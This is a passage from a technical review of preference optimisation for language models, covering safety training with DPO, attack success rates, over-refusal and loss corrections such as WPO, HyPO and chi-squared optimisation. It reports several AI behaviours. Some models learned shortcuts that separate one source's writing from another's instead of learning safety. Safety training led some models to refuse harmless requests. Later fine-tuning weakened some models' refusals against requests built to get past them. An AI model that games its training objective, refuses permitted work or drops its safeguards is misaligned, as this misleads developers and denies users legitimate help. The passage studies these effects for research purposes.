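By GPT-4o's ratings, every model had the lowest rate when trained on its own samples, and cross-source pairs gave rates about four times as high on average. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic HH gave the same pattern. The advantage of own samples over the pool of 11 is less certain, because it is 3 points or less for three of the models, and a rate of 30% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4.6 points. On the keyword measure, the pool of 11 did best for five models and tied with own samples for the sixth.

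The two measures can differ widely. When Mistral v0.1 was trained on the pool of six, 89% of its responses contained no standard refusal keywords, but GPT-4o gave only 3% the top score for harm. On average, cross-source pairs did worst on both measures.

When Wang and colleagues trained the same models on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the source of the responses changed each model's average over five general benchmarks by at most 2 points. Differences on individual benchmarks were sometimes larger. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher when trained on pairs with GPT-4o responses than when trained on their own samples. On the knowledge test MMLU, Mistral v0.3 scored 6 points lower with the GPT-4o pairs. These runs used different prompts from the safety runs, so they don't measure how the safety training affected general ability.

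### Why the cross-source pairs failed

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned who wrote each response instead of what made it safe. They support this by comparing the GPT-4o pairs with own samples:

1. On the GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. On own samples, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high.
2. A linear classifier could tell chosen responses from rejected ones almost perfectly in the GPT-4o pairs. In the own samples, its scores for the two overlapped.
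3. Despite the low loss, the models trained on GPT-4o pairs complied with far more harmful requests. They had apparently met the training objective by using surface features that separate GPT-4o's writing from their own.

This is a practical case of the earlier style example. Once the loss is near zero, the gradient weight on each pair is also near zero, whether or not the policy has learned anything about safety.

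Wang and colleagues tried to identify the shortcut but failed. With the original human-chosen pairs, the success rate was 51%. They then tested three changes separately. The rate was 49% when they matched the average length of the two sides, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The standard error of each difference is about 7 points. These results make it unlikely that any one of the three features explains the failure, but the models may have used several at once or something else.

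Another possible explanation is how the pairs were labelled. In the cross-source pairs, the model's own response was always the rejected one, even if it was a good refusal. The models had already been through safety fine-tuning, so some of their responses probably were refusals, and DPO would have made those less likely. SafeRLHF also contains pairs of two unsafe responses, so a human-chosen response can be harmful. For own samples and pools, a reward model selected both the chosen and rejected responses based on their content, so the comparison changes both the source of the responses and the rule for selecting them.

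Fixing which source supplied the chosen response probably did more damage than using outside text. Both responses in the original pairs came from outside models, yet their average success rate was less than half that of the cross-source pairs. Xu and colleagues also reached a safety rate of 95.8% with outside SafeRLHF pairs after removing those with two safe or two unsafe responses. In the *AIR* experiments, cross-source pairs did best on general benchmarks when either source could supply the chosen response. Wang and colleagues' full results list no rates for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether cross-source pairs made them less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

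### Separability as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues plotted attack success against the linear classifier's loss for all six models and their datasets. Attacks succeeded often where the classifier separated the pairs almost perfectly, least often where it did moderately well, and more often again where it could hardly separate them. They suggest that the responses in these hard-to-separate pairs differ too little in safety, or that the labels contradict each other.

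The plot shows a correlation across datasets that also differ in how the responses were selected, and no experiment changed separability alone. A classifier can also succeed by detecting the distinction the model should learn. For example, if every chosen response is a refusal and every rejected one complies, the classifier can predict the label from the wording. High separability is therefore a reason to check which features the classifier uses, but it doesn't by itself show that a dataset is bad.

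Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make that check by giving the classifier only style. They study pairs in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and a smaller one every rejected response. If a feature such as bold text appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, it predicts the label with accuracy

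$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, and more data from the same two models won't lower it. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses bold text more than the smaller one in mathematics and less in chat, the two gaps may cancel in the average, but a policy that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can still use each gap.

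On answers to school mathematics problems, a classifier using 11 style features, excluding length, ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. DPO on judge-ranked responses from many models raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. By contrast, Geng and colleagues matched the performance of the Tulu 3 data using two Qwen models.

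The judge could account for part of that gap, so Curci and colleagues also drew responses from nine models without a judge, ranking the models by their benchmark scores. Compared with single pairs, this improved the average for three of four trained models, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. They ran no safety tests. Their advice to use more models fits the attack rates in *More is Less*, despite that paper's title, because both pools there did far better than pairs with fixed roles.

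### How much the attack rates can support

AdvBench consists of direct requests, with no attacker who adapts after a refusal, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of resistance to determined misuse. It has also become easy for newer methods. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which trains models on their own responses to a written safety policy, reports a success rate of 0% on all three of its models. Wang and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024.

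Their ratings come from one AI judge, which may overstate harm. In one published example, GPT-4o gave the top score for harm to responses that described a malicious program in general terms and contained no code. The paper also gives a single rate for each model and dataset, although *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harm scores can vary among models fine-tuned in the same way. These limitations are unlikely to eliminate a 40-point gap, but they could change the order of the closer results.

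The test also contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Own samples that weaken refusals

Razin and colleagues got the opposite result with the model's own samples. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by more than half, and refusals fell similarly on held-out prompts. Their models were already fairly safe, and over 70% of their pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues started from models with less post-training and paired the best and worst of several responses, which probably gave them more pairs with a real difference in safety.

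Sampling more answers to a prompt makes it more likely that they include both a refusal and a compliant answer. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, two samples include both 32% of the time, and eight samples do so 83% of the time. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) builds its preference pairs from eight of the model's answers to each prompt. A safety classifier sorts the answers, and the developer discards prompts whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. For each remaining prompt, the highest-scoring safe answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring unsafe answer becomes the rejected response.

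### Over-refusal and lost reasoning

Most evidence on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it may not carry over to DPO. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training on refusals written by GPT-4o made two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters safe on more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

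Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, had reasoning models write their own refusals. They told each model that a prompt was harmful and should be refused, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the model on them without the instruction. The training data also included the model's own answers to harmless prompts. The table compares this data with three datasets that use outside text. "Harmful" is the average percentage of harmful responses on three tests, "over-refusal" is the percentage of harmless requests refused on XSTest, and "reasoning" is the average score on four benchmarks.

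| Training data | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning | R1-Distill-8B: harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1's answers (SafeChain) | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| 1,000 selected teacher answers (STAR-1) | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| Refusals with a fixed line of reasoning (DirectRefusal) | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 | 21.9 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
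| Own refusals and answers | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

Training on a model's own outputs gave the best combined score for harm and over-refusal on six of the seven models tested. The exception was R1-Distill-8B, which STAR-1 made safer but with more over-refusal and weaker reasoning. Only SafeChain uses the same prompts as the self-generated data, so the other datasets differ in their prompts as well as in who wrote the text.

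A more direct test kept the refusal instruction but used training responses from a similar-sized model in another family. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on Qwen3-1.7B's responses made it safer but worse at reasoning. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on R1-Distill's responses, it lost 22.6 points on reasoning.

Without the instruction, training on its own samples did not make Qwen3-8B safer. Lee and colleagues also tested this by sampling five ordinary responses per prompt and keeping a prompt only if all five were safe. This filter keeps 77% of the prompts that a model answers safely 95% of the time, but only 3% of those it answers safely half the time, so it removes nearly all the prompts the model could learn from.

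Even with the instruction, Lee and colleagues saw over-refusal rise slightly on some models, for example from 0.8% to 2.8% on Qwen3-4B. A developer can train against over-refusal by adding harmless prompts where the rejected response is an unnecessary refusal. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) does this in the data for its reward models.

The loss of reasoning ability seems to depend partly on how the safety data is worded. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three outside safety datasets lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%. When the model first rephrased the same data in its own words, the score fell only to between 42.3% and 48.7%. Average safety stayed above 96% in every case.

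*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that even data the model wrote itself can harm reasoning if the developer fixes it before training. Lee and colleagues' results on Qwen3-0.6B suggest a small benefit from drawing fresh samples throughout training. This gave a reasoning score of 45.7%, against 44.0% for the fixed data, with nearly equal safety, but took 37 hours instead of three.

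### Whether safety survives later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on ordinary tasks, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether the source of the new data affects how much refusals weaken. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on general questions with answers written by one Llama model, by several models or by people, then tested them with harmful requests designed to get past refusals.

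Across the four versions of the 8B model, including the original, 39.4% of responses were both harmful and of high quality. The version trained on the model's own answers produced 36.3% of these, compared with the 25% expected from an even split. The 70B model gave fewer dangerous responses when trained only on its own answers than when trained only on the 8B model's. With mixed sources, dangerous responses became more common as the source models grew larger. Training on human answers also weakened refusals, but the harmful responses were often of low quality.

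The result for the 8B model seems to conflict with *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which finds that models forget less of what they have learned when later training data are on-policy. *Retaining by Doing* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and attributes most of the difference in forgetting to reinforcement learning's use of on-policy samples. Schaffelder and Gatt used only supervised fine-tuning, on answers not selected for quality.

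Both studies vary the source of the later data but not the source of the original safety data. To test whether safety lasts longer when a model learns it from its own samples, a researcher would have to train one copy of a model on preference pairs made from its own samples and another on pairs from outside sources until both were equally safe, then fine-tune both on the same harmless task.

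## Changing the loss to correct for mismatched samples

A developer who cannot sample new pairs can change how much each existing pair counts in the loss. Some variants of DPO do this, and others add a penalty or reshape the implicit reward to limit the harm from mismatched data.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is a standard statistical technique for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. If the samples come from $\mu$ and one wants the average loss $\ell$ under $\pi$, one multiplies each sample's loss by a ratio:

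$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ell(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\ell(y)\right].$$

A response that $\pi$ generates twice as often as $\mu$ gets a weight of 2. A preference pair contains two responses, so its weight is the product of the two responses' probability ratios.

In the three-answer example, the SFT model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose training has moved the policy to the best-of-4 distribution, with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34. Pairs of B and C made up 6% of random pairs from the SFT model but would make up 36% of random pairs from the current policy, so each old B–C pair gets a weight of 6. Each old A–B pair gets a weight of 0.38. The weighted data therefore emphasise the B–C comparison, which matters most for the current policy.

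The weights only change how much each pair counts in the loss. They would have no effect under the ideal conditions in which the origin of the responses doesn't matter. They help when the policy cannot fit all the pairs at once. If the old data contain no C, weighting cannot add it.

### Why long responses break the ratio

The probability of a 200-token response is a product of 200 token probabilities. If training makes every token 5% more likely, the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If training makes every token 5% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004. When the loss uses these ratios as weights, a few pairs dominate it.

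Statisticians describe this loss of information with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. For $n$ weighted responses it is

$$\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\pi(y)/\mu(y)\big]}\;\le\;n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

Importance weighting n responses gives an effective sample size of at most n·e^(−KL), which is 67 for 10,000 responses at a KL divergence of 5. For pairs the exponent doubles, so 10,000 pairs at the same divergence have an effective sample size of less than one. Policies trained with DPO can reach KL divergences of 45 or more.

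Practical methods therefore limit the ratio, either by clipping it at a maximum or by normalising it for length. For a 200-token response, length normalisation takes the 200th root, which turns 17,000 back into 1.05. Reinforcement learning methods use both remedies. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists one that clips the weight of each token and another that clips the length-normalised ratio. Both remedies introduce bias, because the reweighted data no longer match the current policy's distribution.

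*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reweights the reward model's training data and flattens the weights even further, raising them to the power 0.001, so that a ratio of 17,000 becomes 1.01. With weights this flat, much of the method's benefit probably comes from something other than the reweighting. In one summarisation test, the method raised the win rate from 59.6% with ordinary PPO to 71.7%, but keeping the old reward model and only moving the KL penalty's reference to a later policy gave 67.5%.

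### WPO: discounting unlikely pairs

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, apply weights to DPO itself. Their method, weighted preference optimisation, multiplies the loss for each pair by one weight per response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The weights come from a thought experiment in which the current policy generates unlimited pairs of responses and a developer keeps only those already labelled in the dataset. Each pair would then appear among those kept in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so the simplest weight for each response is its probability under the current policy.

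This weight leaves out the response's probability under the original sampler. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* points out that it is a correct importance weight only if that sampler chose uniformly among all responses. The thought experiment avoids this problem by counting each distinct pair once, but a style that the original sampler favoured still has too much influence because it appears in many distinct pairs.

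The raw probability of a long response is too small to use as a weight, so Zhou and colleagues use the length-normalised consistency weight that Wang and colleagues later applied to spliced responses. It compares each token's probability with the average for tokens sampled from the policy, which corrects for prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. If ten words are equally likely at every step, each token in the policy's own response has a probability of 0.1, but the average is also 0.1, so the weight is 1.

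Training treats the weights as constants, so the gradient does not pass through them. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that the model could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking the weights instead of learning the preference.

The discount is mild. At the average consistencies Wang and colleagues measured for Gemma, a typical pair from Qwen would get a weight of about 0.29 and a typical pair from Gemma itself about 0.83.

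Zhou and colleagues tested the method on outside pairs from UltraFeedback and on hybrid pairs. For the hybrid pairs, the SFT model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth and then scored all six. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points.

| Pairs | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, WPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, WPO |
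|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Outside | 20.6 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

Reweighting added 1.6 to 5.6 points, whereas switching from outside to hybrid pairs added 12 to 18. Some of that larger gain may reflect the judge's preferences, because a GPT-4 model wrote part of the hybrid data, labelled all of it and judged the test. Zhou and colleagues also used WPO to train each model on its own samples alone. This worked slightly worse than outside pairs for Mistral and better for Llama-3, and hybrid pairs worked best for both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not fully close the gap between outside and on-policy data.

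Weighting pairs by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, but weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. These results fit the squeezing effect, in which the harm comes from pushing down rejected responses that are already unlikely.

Averaged over six other benchmarks, WPO scored below DPO in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. After training on hybrid pairs, Llama-3 scored 66.7% with WPO and 75.1% with DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It had scored 75.8% before this training.

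*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* compared WPO with DPO in six settings. WPO scored 1.0 to 3.3 points higher in three of them and 0.3 to 3.1 points lower in the other three. The SFT model had generated the preference pairs, so there was less mismatch to correct.

### Importance ratios as a brake

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, keep the denominator that WPO drops. They assume that the reference policy wrote the pairs, and multiply the DPO loss by

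$$w=\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right).$$

(The paper prints "max" in this formula, but its text describes an upper limit.) DPO already computes both ratios for its implicit rewards, so the weight adds almost no computation.

The weighting is meant to fix a weakness in how DPO keeps the policy near the reference. When the current policy generates the pairs, part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty. When the reference generated them, that part restrains the policy only on responses the reference tends to give, so probability can shift to other responses. In a small example with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradient of this part with that of a true KL penalty. At low beta, the two gradients could point in opposing directions, but the gradient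 of the weighted version stayed closely aligned with that of the penalty.

The weight also tends to reduce a pair's influence as training proceeds, because DPO often makes both responses less likely. If every token in two 200-token responses becomes 1% less likely, the pair's weight falls to 0.018 and the pair has almost no effect on training. Nguyen and colleagues observed the ratios falling during training and compare the effect to early stopping. A similar mechanism may explain a result in *WPO*, where DPO's performance declined sharply after two epochs on UltraFeedback while WPO's stayed stable for five.

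The over-optimisation test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Reddit summaries. The same reward model labelled the preference pairs and judged the summaries. At a beta of 0.01, the performance of DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then declined as their KL divergence kept growing. The importance-weighted version's KL divergence stopped growing at about 30, and its performance did not decline.

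On Anthropic HH, GPT-4 preferred the importance-weighted model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the importance-weighted model's win rate was 6.3% and DPO's was 5.8%, a difference within the noise.

These two tests used pairs that other models wrote, from Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, so the ratio was not a true importance weight. A true weight would need the probability that the original writer gave each response. Nobody can compute this for a person, and outsiders usually cannot obtain it for a proprietary model. Even with the right denominator but without the cap, a KL divergence of 30 would leave an effective sample size close to zero. The brake therefore explains the results better than an accurate simulation of on-policy data does.

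### HyPO: fresh samples without labels

Song and colleagues address the same drift by sampling new responses from the policy during training. Their proof that DPO needs data covering every policy it might reach starts with a case of three possible responses, only two of which the reference policy ever produces. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for those two are both 0.01 too low. The difference between the rewards is still correct, so the error doesn't affect the DPO loss. But at a beta of 0.1, both responses' probabilities are about 9.5% below their ideal values, and the missing probability goes to the third response. Because the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite.

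RLHF cannot move a policy arbitrarily far from the reference if its reward model has bounded scores. When all scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, no policy can gain more than $2R'$ in reward over the reference. A policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty therefore has a penalty of at most $2R'$, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. The data only need to cover policies within that distance.

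Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds this restraint to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of old pairs. The current policy generates a new response to each prompt, and HyPO estimates the KL term from how much more likely each response is under the current policy than under the reference. In the three-response case, nearly one in ten new samples would be the third response, and each would incur a huge penalty. HyPO has to generate responses during training, but it needs no labels or reward model for them. The developer sets $\lambda$ by trial and error because the true bound on the rewards is unknown.

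Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per method.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 45 | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69 | 49 |

PPO still had higher win rates on this task. In a chat experiment that trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. In the tests by Li and Khashabi, HyPO beat DPO on outside pairs by up to 3.9 points but did worse than mixing in pairs of the model's own samples.

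Because the fresh samples have no labels, they can be used to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference, but not whether it has improved. If the policy starts producing a better answer that the reference rarely gives, HyPO penalises that answer just as it would a worse one.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak. Their alternative needs no new samples and changes one line of DPO. Let $z$ be the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta\log z$, and chi-squared preference optimisation replaces it with

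$$\beta\,(z+\log z).$$

The new term corresponds to a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which averages $z$ over the policy's responses, whereas KL divergence averages $\log z$. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 1,000 to the chi-squared average and 6.9 to the KL average.

The average of $z$ also determines the effective sample size in importance weighting. Huang and colleagues show that it limits how much an error in the learned rewards can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Penalising this average makes the method pessimistic, meaning that the policy avoids responses whose rewards cannot be confirmed from the data. In theory, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

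For the two sky answers, with a reward gap of 1.0 and a beta of 0.1, DPO's target is a 22,000-fold increase in the odds. Under the new formula, if the worse answer keeps its probability, the better one has to become only 8.8 times as likely. Over 200 tokens, that is an increase in probability of about 1.1% per token.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a learner that guesses wrong. Half of the time, the reference policy gives a familiar answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers have a probability of 0.5% each, and one is worth 1 while the other, like all remaining answers, is worth 0. About one in seven datasets of 100 pairs contains neither rare answer, so the learner cannot tell which one is good. The table shows what happens at a beta of 0.1 if it picks the wrong one.

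| Policy | Familiar answer | Worthless rare answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

If the guess had been right, DPO would have earned 0.80 and the chi-squared policy only 0.50, because pessimism limits how far the policy shifts toward unseen responses, whether they are good or bad.

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three runs per setting. The figures are win rates in percent.

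| Beta | Epochs | DPO | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

At the usual setting, a beta of 0.05 and one epoch, the two methods perform equally well. The new loss mainly limits the harm from long training and low values of beta. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, it had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 6.9%, but scored lower than DPO on Anthropic HH (67.2% against 71.1%) and MT-Bench (5.09 against 5.39).

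### Keeping the chosen response likely

Another group of methods targets likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the chosen responses less likely. The usual remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right],$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the weight. Iterative reasoning preference optimisation, a 2024 method that trains a model on its own correct and incorrect solutions, uses a term of this kind, and so did Meta for Llama 3.

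The fine-tuning term is useful when the chosen responses come from outside the policy, because it keeps raising their log-probability after DPO has nearly stopped doing so. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of 0.05 at the start, which falls to 0.001 once the implicit reward gap reaches 4.6. For a 200-token response and an $\alpha$ of 1, the fine-tuning term pushes with a constant strength of 0.005. It is therefore weaker than DPO at first and stronger later, when the implicit reward separates the two responses but the policy is still unlikely to generate the chosen one.

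The extra term is useful only if the chosen response is worth imitating. In the delta learning experiments, fine-tuning on weak models' chosen responses made the model worse, and the extra term would tend to do the same.

DPO-Positive, another variant from 2024, subtracts a penalty from the implicit reward gap only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. This keeps the response's probability from falling below its reference value. For a response from an outside source, that value is already very low, so DPO-Positive prevents the probability from falling further but doesn't teach the policy to write such responses.

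Neither approach controls where the remaining probability goes. Raising a long response's probability from $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-50}$ still leaves almost all of the probability on other text. Huang and colleagues analyse a related method that adds a fine-tuning term on the reference policy's samples. They prove that it lacks their own method's guarantee unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property, which language models do not have. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation test, DPO with a fine-tuning term still over-optimised at a beta of 0.01. On Anthropic HH, it scored 66.5% with GPT-4 as the judge, below plain DPO.

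### Reweighting or resampling

Reweighting works best when the old data contain the right responses in the wrong proportions. In the earlier coverage example, the poorer sampler produced the good analogy for only about one prompt in 830. Giving that one response a weight of 1,000 produces a noisy training signal from a single example, and clipping removes most of the weight.

The lower bound that Kim and colleagues prove for learning from the starting model's pairs applies to reweighted losses too.

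*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares offline DPO, which uses old samples, with online DPO, which uses new ones, on a model that predicts protein structures. Both methods could make the same number of calls to a scoring program. With 100 calls, they did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every number of calls tested. The comparison covers one protein, with five runs per setting, and does not include a reweighted loss. It also equalises only the scoring calls, so it does not account for the computation needed to generate new samples.
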